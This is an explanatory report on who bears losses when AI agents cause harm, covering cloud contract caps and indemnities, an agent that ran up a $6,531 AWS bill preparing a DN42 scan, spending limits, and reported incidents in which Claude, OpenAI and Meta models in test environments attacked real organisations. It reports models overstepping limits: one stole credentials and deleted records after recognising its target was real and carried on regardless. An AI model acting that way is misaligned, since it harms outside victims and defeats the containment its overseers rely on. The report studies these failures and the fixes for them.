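CoSAI sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from 0, where the system only provides information, to 5, where it makes decisions in several areas and people check them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or their organisation is accountable, because a person starts each action. At levels 2 and 3, accountability moves to the application developer, who has to build the approval steps or enforce the guardrails. At levels 4 and 5, the supplier of the agent platform shares that accountability.

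That sharing may not help an operator like Larkfield. If Larkfield rents only machines and builds its own agent on them, it is both the platform supplier and the application developer, so it holds both shares of the accountability. Another firm takes on part of the responsibility only if Larkfield buys an agent platform from it.

CoSAI's practical duties are more useful. Every autonomous agent must have a way for people to intervene immediately. CoSAI's example scale runs from gentle correction to emergency shutdown, and includes an immediate halt within about ten seconds of a safety violation. For agents at levels 4 and 5, organisations should test the off switch every month or after each deployment, and keep complete records of actions and of messages between agents. At level 5, they should also have testers attack the agent's decision boundaries at least once a quarter.

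None of this assigns losses, but after a breakout a claimant might cite the monthly test as evidence of what a careful operator does, and an operator that kept the records could use them in its defence. A court might give the framework little weight, though, because it is voluntary and dates only from May 2026. CoSAI also noted that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by then.

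### A $10 million loss

Suppose Larkfield has grown and now pays AWS $300,000 a year, all for services its agent uses, and Anthropic another $100,000. The agent breaks out and costs Oakes, the payments company that never dealt with Larkfield, $10 million. Both firms are American. Oakes proves that Larkfield was negligent, so Larkfield owes it the full amount, with no cap.

Larkfield first tries to recover the loss from AWS. If AWS's platform worked as it should, Larkfield gets nothing. If a failure by AWS contributed to the breakout, the cap limits Larkfield's recovery to $300,000, or 3% of the loss. Larkfield may not get even that, because AWS could argue that the money it paid Oakes is an indirect loss, which the agreement excludes.

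Anthropic's indemnity does not cover Oakes's claim, because the claim does not involve intellectual property. Larkfield would have to show that Anthropic broke the contract or was itself negligent, and could recover $100,000 at most. Anthropic could make the same argument about indirect losses. At best, Larkfield recovers $400,000 and bears the remaining $9.6 million.

Larkfield's position gets worse if Oakes also sues the suppliers. Suppose a court orders Larkfield to pay $7 million and AWS to pay $3 million for ignoring clear warnings. AWS then asks Larkfield for the $3 million and its legal fees under the uncapped indemnity. If AWS succeeds, Larkfield pays the whole $10 million and both companies' legal fees.

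Larkfield could reasonably answer that the indemnity does not cover AWS's own negligence. Washington law governs AWS's agreement with American customers, and in *Northwest Airlines v. Hughes Air Corp.* (1985) the state's supreme court held that an indemnity covers the protected party's own negligence only if the contract spells that out clearly. AWS's clause covers claims "concerning" the customer's use and does not mention AWS's negligence. AWS might therefore have to pay its $3 million share itself, though it could reply that the words "any third-party claim" are clear enough.

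If Modal were the host instead, its indemnity probably wouldn't cover an ordinary negligence claim by Oakes, because it concerns intellectual property and unlawful customer data. Even if the indemnity applied, Larkfield would owe Modal no more than $300,000, so Modal would bear at least $2.7 million of a $3 million judgment.

The indemnity Larkfield owes Anthropic is harder to predict. Larkfield must cover judgments on claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The task Larkfield gave the agent is an input. Much of what the agent reads while working is probably an input too, because its software sends that material back to the model. On a broad reading, nearly any claim about an agent relates to its inputs. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of law, but those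 exceptions do not include ordinary negligence.

| Supplier | Most Larkfield can recover | Most Larkfield can owe under its indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $300,000, if AWS was at fault | No limit, though perhaps not for AWS's own negligence |
| Modal, in place of AWS | $300,000, and nothing for a broken warranty | $300,000, and probably nothing for this claim |
| Anthropic | $100,000, if Anthropic was at fault | No limit, if the claim relates to inputs or prohibited use |

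Larkfield can owe AWS money under the indemnity even if Oakes never sues AWS. If Oakes subpoenas AWS's records to support a claim over Larkfield's use of AWS, Larkfield has to pay for the time AWS's staff spend responding, at AWS's hourly rates.

Larkfield also cannot resolve all these claims in one case. Oakes can sue it before a jury, but Larkfield must take its claim against AWS to arbitration and its claim against Anthropic to a separate arbitration in San Francisco. The jury might blame Larkfield for an AWS fault that the arbitrator later decides never happened, or the other way round. AWS must also let Larkfield control the defence of any claim that Larkfield indemnifies, so Larkfield could be defending AWS in court while accusing it in arbitration.

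An indemnity protects a host only up to the amount the customer can pay. If Larkfield has $2 million in assets, AWS cannot recover $3 million from it, and Oakes has a strong reason to sue the suppliers. A host with many small tenants may therefore have less protection than its contracts appear to provide.

### What large customers negotiate

Customers on standard terms may also have to accept later changes. AWS can change most of its agreement by posting a new version, and Anthropic's updates normally take effect after thirty days. Modal's agreement changes only if both sides sign.

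Large customers often sign a separate agreement. They typically ask for a liability cap of several years' fees, a higher limit for data breaches, exceptions for gross negligence, and a narrower indemnity. Hosts resist unlimited liability because a single fault can affect thousands of customers at once, and the host could then owe far more than it earned from all of them.

A liability cap of three years' fees would raise Larkfield's maximum recovery from AWS to $900,000, only 9% of Oakes's loss. Removing AWS's own negligence from the indemnity could be worth $3 million to Larkfield. A tenant that runs agents should probably negotiate the indemnity before the cap, especially if the indemnity it owes its host is uncapped.

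Terms that a parent company negotiates with AWS may not cover all of its subsidiaries. If a subsidiary relies on the parent's deal only because the parent has linked their accounts, the deal applies only if the AWS company that serves the subsidiary signed it. A German subsidiary, for instance, normally contracts with AWS's Luxembourg company. If only AWS's American company signed the deal, the subsidiary could be running its agents under the standard indemnity while its parent assumes the negotiated terms apply.

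Standard terms can also improve for customers who never negotiate. In 2017, AWS gave everyone on its online agreement uncapped protection against intellectual property claims, according to the company's list of revisions, *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026). A host could make a similar promise about breakouts, but it would need a way to price the risk.

### When courts refuse to enforce a cap

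American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, even when the loss is far larger than the fees. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in a bidding program made a building contractor's bid $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the software licence's limits on liability. Larkfield would face that precedent in a dispute with AWS.

Deliberate harm is the clearest exception. California Civil Code section 1668 bars contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the statute also covers clauses that limit damages for wilful injury without excluding them entirely. The ruling matters for Modal and Anthropic because their standard terms mostly apply California law to American customers.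 But companies can still limit what they owe for a plain breach of contract, and a host will rarely intend the harm an agent causes.

Gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care, is more likely in a breakout. A host might be grossly negligent if it received repeated, specific warnings that an agent was attacking other companies and did nothing for days. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a release signed before an accident generally cannot excuse gross negligence. Washington courts have taken a similar view of releases for sports injuries. A court might treat a cap between two companies more leniently, because it still leaves the claimant with some money, whereas the injured people in those cases had given up their claims entirely.

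These arguments are possible under AWS's agreement because its cap does not apply where the law forbids limiting liability by contract. AWS added references to such legal limits in September 2025. For customers in the European Union, neither the cap nor the exclusions apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. American customers have no such clause and would have to persuade an arbitrator, whose decision a court can review only on narrow grounds.

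Consumers have a better chance than businesses of getting out of a contract term. Courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair in its content or in how one side obtained it. They are more willing to do so for an individual who had no real choice. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, presumes that limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but does not presume this for commercial losses. A cloud service is not a consumer good, so the rule would apply only by analogy. Someone who runs an agent at home could also argue that no consumer would have understood the indemnity, but an arbitrator would expect Larkfield, a software company, to have read the contract.

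## An agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill

In May 2026, an AI agent with full access to its operator's AWS account ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day while preparing to scan a hobbyist network called DN42. AWS charged the operator's account and later reduced the bill to $1,894. The agent used access its operator had given it and did not bypass any limits, so the case is about who pays for an agent's excess spending rather than for an escape.

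### Five large machines for a small job

DN42 is a private network where volunteers practise with the technology behind the internet's main connections. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account by a network engineer who takes part in DN42. On May 9, the agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It said its deadline was the following week, when the AWS key its user had given it would expire. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

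DN42's members often scan one another's computers for reachable services. By custom, they announce a scan first, let others opt out and keep the traffic to a reasonable rate. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent planned a much bigger scan, choosing five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". That much traffic could have overwhelmed the small rented servers that most DN42 members use. The agent then ran its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The bill came to $6,531, while community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

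Some DN42 members deliberately added to the bill. Lan Tian describes how they kept the agent busy with pointless calculations and ran up its charges for outgoing traffic. It is unclear how much this added. The operator could argue that the members should pay for that part, though a court might have little sympathy, given what the agent was there to do.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. Lan Tian presumably learned the size of the bill from the operator, whom DN42's members knew only online. One member had suspected a scam from the first message, and the operator's later request for donations fits that suspicion. But other customers have reported similar bills, so the case is a useful example even if some of its details are wrong.

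### Who paid, and who gained

AWS gave up $4,637.30, or 71% of the bill, and left the operator with the remaining 29%. The operator also asked the public for donations, arguing that the AI had made the mistake. Any donations would have reduced the operator's share.

AWS probably didn't have to reduce the bill, because its agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. The operator's argument for donations was weak, since the public had no part in choosing the agent or its permissions. Someone who believed the AI was at fault would ask its developer to pay, but developers such as Anthropic supply their models "as is".

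Expecting a refund like this can weaken an operator's incentive to spend an afternoon setting limits. But nobody can count on AWS to forgive 71% of a bill, and the remaining $1,894 is still a painful sum for a hobby project. According to chat logs cited by InfoQ, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might have chosen a smaller server, but narrower permissions would have protected the operator even from a bad one.

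Forgiving $4,637 costs the host less than $4,637, because that figure is a selling price. AWS's cost was the electricity, the wear on its hardware and the lost revenue from any other customers it could have served with the same machines. If this came to $1,500, AWS would still have made $394 after the refund from machines nobody needed. A host earns money from unwanted usage whenever the customer pays for it, and many customers will probably pay a bill that is $80 too high without complaining. Refunding shocking bills protects the host's reputation but gives it little reason to prevent small unwanted charges.

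Donors gain nothing from the usage, and their money goes to AWS. Their only way to make the next agent safer is to refuse to donate.

Hosts that give refunds at their own discretion can also treat similar customers differently. Google Cloud considers billing adjustments case by case for customers whose accounts someone has misused, according to its *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student's public appeal for help, Wang describes a Google Cloud bill of £11,550 for a job meant to run for four hours. One reply suggests that Google was requiring the student to pay it. A customer whose story spreads widely may do better than one who complains privately, although it is not clear that publicity influenced AWS in the DN42 case.

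### Stolen keys and a $30,000 bill

A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in one day. InfoQ reports that thieves had taken access keys from one of the agency's virtual machines and used them to run Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-rental service. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used a cheaper model, and expected to pay less than $100.

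The agency was careless with its keys, but two AWS defaults made the theft more expensive. The keys allowed full use of Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed a switch that controlled access to models, so all of them were available. The thieves may have profited, because they can resell access to a model immediately, whereas they would first have to find a use for stolen computing power, such as mining cryptocurrency.

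A reported Bedrock bill of about $30,000 seems to have come from a customer's own AI workload using far more than the customer expected. The most direct remedy would have been a limit on requests inside that customer's software. The agency needed temporary credentials instead of permanent keys, and the DN42 operator needed to stop the agent from starting large machines.

These differences mostly don't matter under AWS's standard agreement, but the cause of the charges might still affect a refund. Refunding charges run up by a thief seems less likely to encourage carelessness, because customers have other reasons to keep thieves out of their accounts.

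### Why the alert comes after the money has gone

AWS's billing data can lag actual use by up to 24 hours. AWS Budgets, which sends spending alerts, relies on the same data. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, compares the tool to a smoke alarm.

The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour. If its operator had set an alert at $100, the agent would have passed that amount in about 22 minutes. But if the alert email had taken a full day to arrive, the agent would have spent roughly another $6,500 by then. The operator might also not read the email right away. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of a warning that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and stays unread until Monday.

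Operators can get faster warnings by monitoring the agent's activity instead of its spending. AWS's activity log records a new machine within minutes of its start. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the $14,000 theft, recommends alerts on those records and rules that block expensive machine types. An agent that can start only small machines will spend money more slowly, even if nobody is watching.

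Unlike an alert, a hard spending limit makes the host cut off the service without waiting for anyone to respond. The cutoff can still come slightly late. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that Google's limits for AI services take effect within minutes because they use quick estimates of the cost. PPC Land reports a delay of about ten minutes for the limits on Google's Gemini models, and the customer pays for any excess during that time. If thieves spent $14,000 evenly over a day, ten minutes would cost about $97.

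### The limits on offer

Neither AWS nor Google Cloud turns on a hard spending limit by default, and both introduced theirs only recently. Google began a private trial in April 2026 and a public one in July. The limits became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). AWS announced its limit on September 16, four months after the DN42 bill, and has released it to a limited number of customers. On December 4, Convective still said that AWS sells no hard limit, which remains true in practice for everyone outside that group.

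The details below come from AWS and from Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | No |
| Scope | A whole project | One service within one project |
| Services covered | All the project's resources | Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions |
| Lowest setting | $20, or AWS's estimate of likely spending if that is higher | No stated minimum |
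| At the limit | AWS pauses the project | Google blocks new use of the service, but machines and storage already running keep charging |
| Spending over the limit | AWS says the bill will not grow past the limit | Customer pays |
| Restart | Customer raises the limit; AWS deletes the data after 90 days without action | Automatic at the start of the next month, or earlier by hand |

Google's cap would not have stopped the five large virtual machines, because the four services it covers don't include ordinary virtual machines. AWS's limit could have stopped them if the agent couldn't raise it. Only a project's owners can manage that limit, but an agent with an owner's full access might raise it to finish its task.

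The two hosts also seem to treat overruns differently. AWS refers to "usage that was not charged" when a customer restarts a paused project, which suggests AWS absorbs the excess at least until then. If so, AWS has more financial reason than Google to detect runaway spending quickly, because Google bills the customer for whatever accumulates during the delay.

Customers can also build their own controls. AWS publishes a free add-on that can stop or delete resources when a budget runs out, but by default it only sends a reminder. Model developers also offer spending limits, and Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026) explains how to set them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a limit could stop an agent by cutting off its model, but any machines the agent had already rented elsewhere would keep running and costing money, with no agent left to manage them.

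### The risk of stopping a live service

Hosts have a good reason to be cautious about hard spending limits, because a shop that suddenly becomes popular may reach its limit and have its website taken offline. AWS calls reaching a limit "a disruptive experience" and sets a minimum for the limit so that normal variation is unlikely to trigger it. It designed the feature for experiments and learning, and recommends it for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable.

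Stopping a service can also destroy a customer's trained AI model. AWS offers an optional control that pauses a project's most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. For some customised models, the customer can stop the charges only by deleting the reserved capacity. This also deletes the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), so the customer has to train it again.

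Billing data can be wrong as well as late. In July 2026, an AWS error produced estimated charges as high as $2.5 trillion, according to The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*. One user reported panicking and destroying everything on the account. The Stack reports that AWS displayed wrong estimates for about a day and a half, and that customers may have received false budget alerts. If every account had had a hard limit based on those estimates, AWS might have shut down many working businesses over money they did not owe.

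Without a limit, customers can also resort to drastic measures. McMullin and Gupta (2026) say in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*, Google's announcement of its spend caps, that many companies had built their own emergency stops, some of which removed the account's means of payment. A pause that the host designs and the customer can reverse is safer.

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, wants hosts to turn on budget caps by default and let customers remove them by ticking a clearly worded box. He expects most customers to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is probably right for hobbyists and small agencies, but a hospital or a payments company could lose far more from an hour offline. Such customers could opt out, and the ticked box would give the host evidence that they had knowingly accepted the risk.

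Operators can avoid much of this conflict by giving each agent its own account or project, so that reaching the agent's spending limit doesn't shut down the company's website. This works best for experiments and overnight jobs, where a pause does little harm. It is less useful for an agent that answers customers all day, because pausing the agent interrupts a live service.

A spending limit protects the operator from its own computing bill but does little for outsiders. An agent could damage another company's records with a few dollars' worth of computing, well below even a $20 limit.

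## Anthropic, Irregular and victims who did not notice

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests ran in an environment owned by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. A mistake had left the environment open to the internet. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

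### A search through 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had found the three incidents by July 24, and it notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27.

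Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. In six runs, or about one in 23,500, the model attacked a real organisation instead. Four of those runs hit the same organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed.

That count was too low. In August, while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate, Anthropic found a set of runs that its search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

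| Model | Runs | Whom it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Stolen credentials, user data downloaded in bulk, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran harmful software it had published, then a security company's database | Stolen credentials |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Unauthorised access; the model stopped once it concluded the target was real |
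| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Outsiders' systems, in January | No worse than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

The July report mentioned that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, but the deletions appeared only in the September assessment. The deletions could help the company in court if a judge counted the records as damaged property.

### Who set the connection and who gave the task

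OpenAI set the limits for its own agents, gave them their task and monitored the results. In Anthropic's case, Anthropic and Irregular shared that work. Irregular built the environment, controlled its internet connection and chose the fictional targets. Anthropic supplied the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and told the models in a prompt that they had no internet access. If Irregular rented the machines from a cloud company, standard terms like those of AWS would make Irregular responsible to that company for whatever Claude did on them.

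Anthropic calls the mistake a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without the isolation controls in place and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). His account puts more of the blame on Irregular. But some of Irregular's tests need internet access to be realistic, so if Anthropic never clearly asked for a sealed environment, Irregular could argue that it delivered what Anthropic ordered. The contract and the messages between the companies would probably settle this.

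Either company could have tested every connection beforehand or watched the logs during the runs, and Anthropic says that either step would have exposed the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment to contain its models. It had spent the spring tightening its own security, but that work missed, "above all", tests run by outside firms.

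Irregular says in its defence that its logs are full of hostile activity by design, that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, and that fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong. These are fair reasons for missing a bad run, but poor ones for missing the open internet connection, because checking for one takes about a minute.

The models' behaviour also affects how much of the loss should fall on Anthropic. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It withdrew that view in September. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and had carried on. Researchers also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model was about as willing to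 attack as before. It abandoned its original plan only when they inserted an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet.

Anthropic had reported milder forms of this recklessness in earlier models. A victim could cite those reports to argue that the harm was foreseeable, which would make it harder for Anthropic to leave the whole loss with Irregular.

### What a contractor changes for the victim

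Under American law, a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness, though courts make exceptions for some dangerous kinds of work. The company is still liable for its own carelessness, such as giving unclear instructions. A victim would therefore probably sue both companies, and each would have a reason to blame the other.

Suppose a victim loses $400,000, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to a testing firm and 40% to the developer that hired it. In some American states, the victim can collect the full amount from either. If the developer pays, it can seek $240,000 from the testing firm, but a $100,000 liability cap in their contract could leave the developer bearing $300,000. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the victim bears the risk that the testing firm cannot pay. If that firm has only $50,000, the victim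 ends up $190,000 short, even though the developer could have covered the difference.

A developer could avoid part of its liability in those states by giving risky tests to a small contractor. Anthropic had better reasons for using Irregular, since outside testers offer more varied exercises and an independent view of its models. But the arrangement would have the same effect on a victim's chances of recovering damages.

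### Irregular's account

Irregular published its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August, after several of its customers had made their disclosures. Irregular attributes the choice of target name to "human oversight". Its staff normally check that an invented company name does not belong to a real one, but they missed a little-known website. Models from several of Irregular's customers then attacked that site. Irregular says it disabled the test, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties knew.

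Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share a cause and still be separate incidents. The number of incidents could affect who pays, because contracts and insurance policies sometimes set limits per incident.

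Woodward also noticed that one of Irregular's assurances was narrow. The company said it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems, but its customers were the AI companies, not the firms that the models had attacked.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had also attacked a real website that shared its name with Irregular's fictional target, and had found and used login details for it. If models from several developers entered the same little-known site, its owner may be unable to tell which of them caused which damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. A court might do the same here, although the developers' records could probably show what each model did. Irregular is the simplest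 company to sue because it was involved in every run, but it is much smaller than the developers.

### Meta's version

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company during a test. In a statement to CNN, its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and described Irregular as an independent testing company that Meta uses. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement.

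Meta's wording would suit a company that intended to pass the loss to its contractor. Anthropic had acknowledged a shared misunderstanding and checks that both companies had missed, so it would have more trouble arguing that Irregular should pay for everything. Neither statement limits what a victim can claim. Mann's source in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems. The victim would have had to find and reverse those changes.

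Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when it had notified the organisations affected and how it normally helps firms that its models break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google was the last of the four developers to disclose that its models were involved. Irregular says it told all four in late July.

### A promise about repairs

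Anthropic wrote in July that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to the engineering practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame. The promise is about how Anthropic will run its tests. It neither commits the company to compensating anyone nor releases Irregular from any claim. Anthropic also said it was working to "remediate" the incidents with the two organisations it had reached, and Irregular said it was still addressing any impact. Neither company has said whether this help includes money.

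No payment to any of the victims is publicly known. Martin (2026) reported in early August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not answered questions about whether victims were considering legal action. The victims remain unnamed, so a private settlement is possible. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Meta and three other AI companies in November, but the suit, as Nagle (2026) describes it in *Just the Docs*, seeks to freeze the development of the most advanced AI.

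The fixes are substantial. Anthropic has asked every outside firm that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment by default and verify the seal before each test. Testers should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, since a model that cannot reach its target may look for another. They should phrase limits as instructions, and a live monitor should end any run that goes outside them. If a contractor agreed to these terms and then skipped the pre-test check, Anthropic would have a stronger claim against it for any compensation Anthropic had to pay.

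American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, so the new rules may not help past victims much. Anthropic's admission that earlier checks could have prevented the incidents might help them more. The published rules do not require testers to compensate outsiders, carry insurance or notify firms attacked by a model.

### Losses nobody knows to claim

Hugging Face discovered its intruder before it knew who was responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything, so they could not have made a claim without the disclosure. If the company with the deleted records had noticed the gap, it might have suspected a software fault or an ordinary criminal and restored what it could at its own expense. The people whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded were even less able to make a claim, because they depended on that company to tell them.

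The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence of it, and examined that evidence only because of an unrelated event. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July. Companies also have a financial reason not to search, since they may find evidence that supports claims against them.

Late notice can also weaken a claim. The activity history that AWS provides by default goes back 90 days. A victim that relied on it would probably have lost its own record of an April intrusion by July 27, and of the January one long before Anthropic found it in August. It would then need Anthropic's records to show what the model had done. Notice also brings expenses, because the victim has to investigate, replace its credentials and perhaps warn its customers, but it then knows which company to try to recover those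 costs from.

Faster detection is possible. On July 25, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a test in which it deliberately gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions, concluded that they had done no harm, and notified the people and platforms affected. The models in this test had more freedom than Irregular's were supposed to have, but outsiders learned of the problem within days or weeks instead of months.

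Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a company ask its AI suppliers and testing firms for a contractual promise to report any incident that reaches it. This would help a company that deals with Anthropic or Irregular, but the owner of a website that happens to share its name with a fictional target has no such contract. That owner would depend on the developer and the tester promising each other to notify outsiders, and probably could not enforce the promise unless their contract gave outsiders the right to.

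## The lawsuits against OpenAI and American liability law

Two lawsuits in San Francisco accuse OpenAI of breaking California law through the July break-in at Hugging Face. Neither asks for damages to cover Hugging Face's losses, although both plaintiffs object to outsiders paying for OpenAI's tests. The state argues in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from those tests. Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover what it spent, and each claim available under American law has a weak point.

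### The two complaints

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. Details of the first case come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Details of the second come from the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

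| | LASST | State of California |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | The same two, plus parties not yet named |
| Claims | Unfair competition, resting largely on the state's computer crime law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main allegations | OpenAI knowingly caused access to Hugging Face's systems, took data and introduced harmful code | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warnings, and misled the public |
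| Remedies | Court orders against unauthorised access and unfair practices; legal fees | Court orders, civil penalties, and the return of money |
| OpenAI's public answer | "Completely without merit" | The suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found |
| Stage in early December | Complaint filed, no reported ruling | Complaint filed, no reported ruling |

LASST could not sue for damages under the computer crime law, because only the owner or renter of the affected computers can. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice that breaks another law. The claimant must have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's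 supreme court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss. OpenAI could answer that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's ordinary work.

LASST also argues that passing the harm of unsafe decisions on to others is itself an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes a court order would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. But the main order he seeks would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission, which is already illegal. The order would let a judge punish OpenAI for contempt after another break-in, though OpenAI could again reply that nobody there knew. An order setting conditions for OpenAI's tests, such as verifying before each run that the test environment is sealed, would be easier to enforce.

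Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's case (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Whitmer called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST went ahead because the company was not acting.

Bonta's case covers much more than the events of July. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

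### What the state could make OpenAI pay

News reports differ on what money California wants from OpenAI. Smalley writes that Bonta wants the company to restore what people and organisations lost. Stanciuc reports that the state requested disgorgement, which means giving up profits. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports this request.

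Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law is narrower than Smalley's description suggests. It returns money or property that the defendant acquired through the unfair practice. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), a broker said it had lost a commission of more than $30 million because a competitor's agent bribed officials. The California Supreme Court refused restitution because the broker had never owned the commission and the competitor had not taken it from the broker.

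Hugging Face has a similar problem. It paid its own staff and outside specialists, and none of that money reached OpenAI. Suppose it spent $2 million on its response, and the agents used $3,000 worth of computing on its servers. A court might order OpenAI to pay for the computing, since OpenAI arguably received it, but could not order OpenAI to pay the $2 million as restitution. OpenAI's subscribers have a better case for restitution if they can show that misleading assurances about safety persuaded them to pay.

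Disgorgement could involve larger sums, because it can cover profits that did not come from the victim. A 2023 California law lets the attorney general ask for it in unfair competition cases, but the money goes to a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. The state would also have to identify the profits. The research model behind most of the break-in was never on sale, so any profit from testing it is indirect.

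The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, a million recipients could bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. Judges have a lot of discretion and would be unlikely to go that far. The county and the state would share any penalty.

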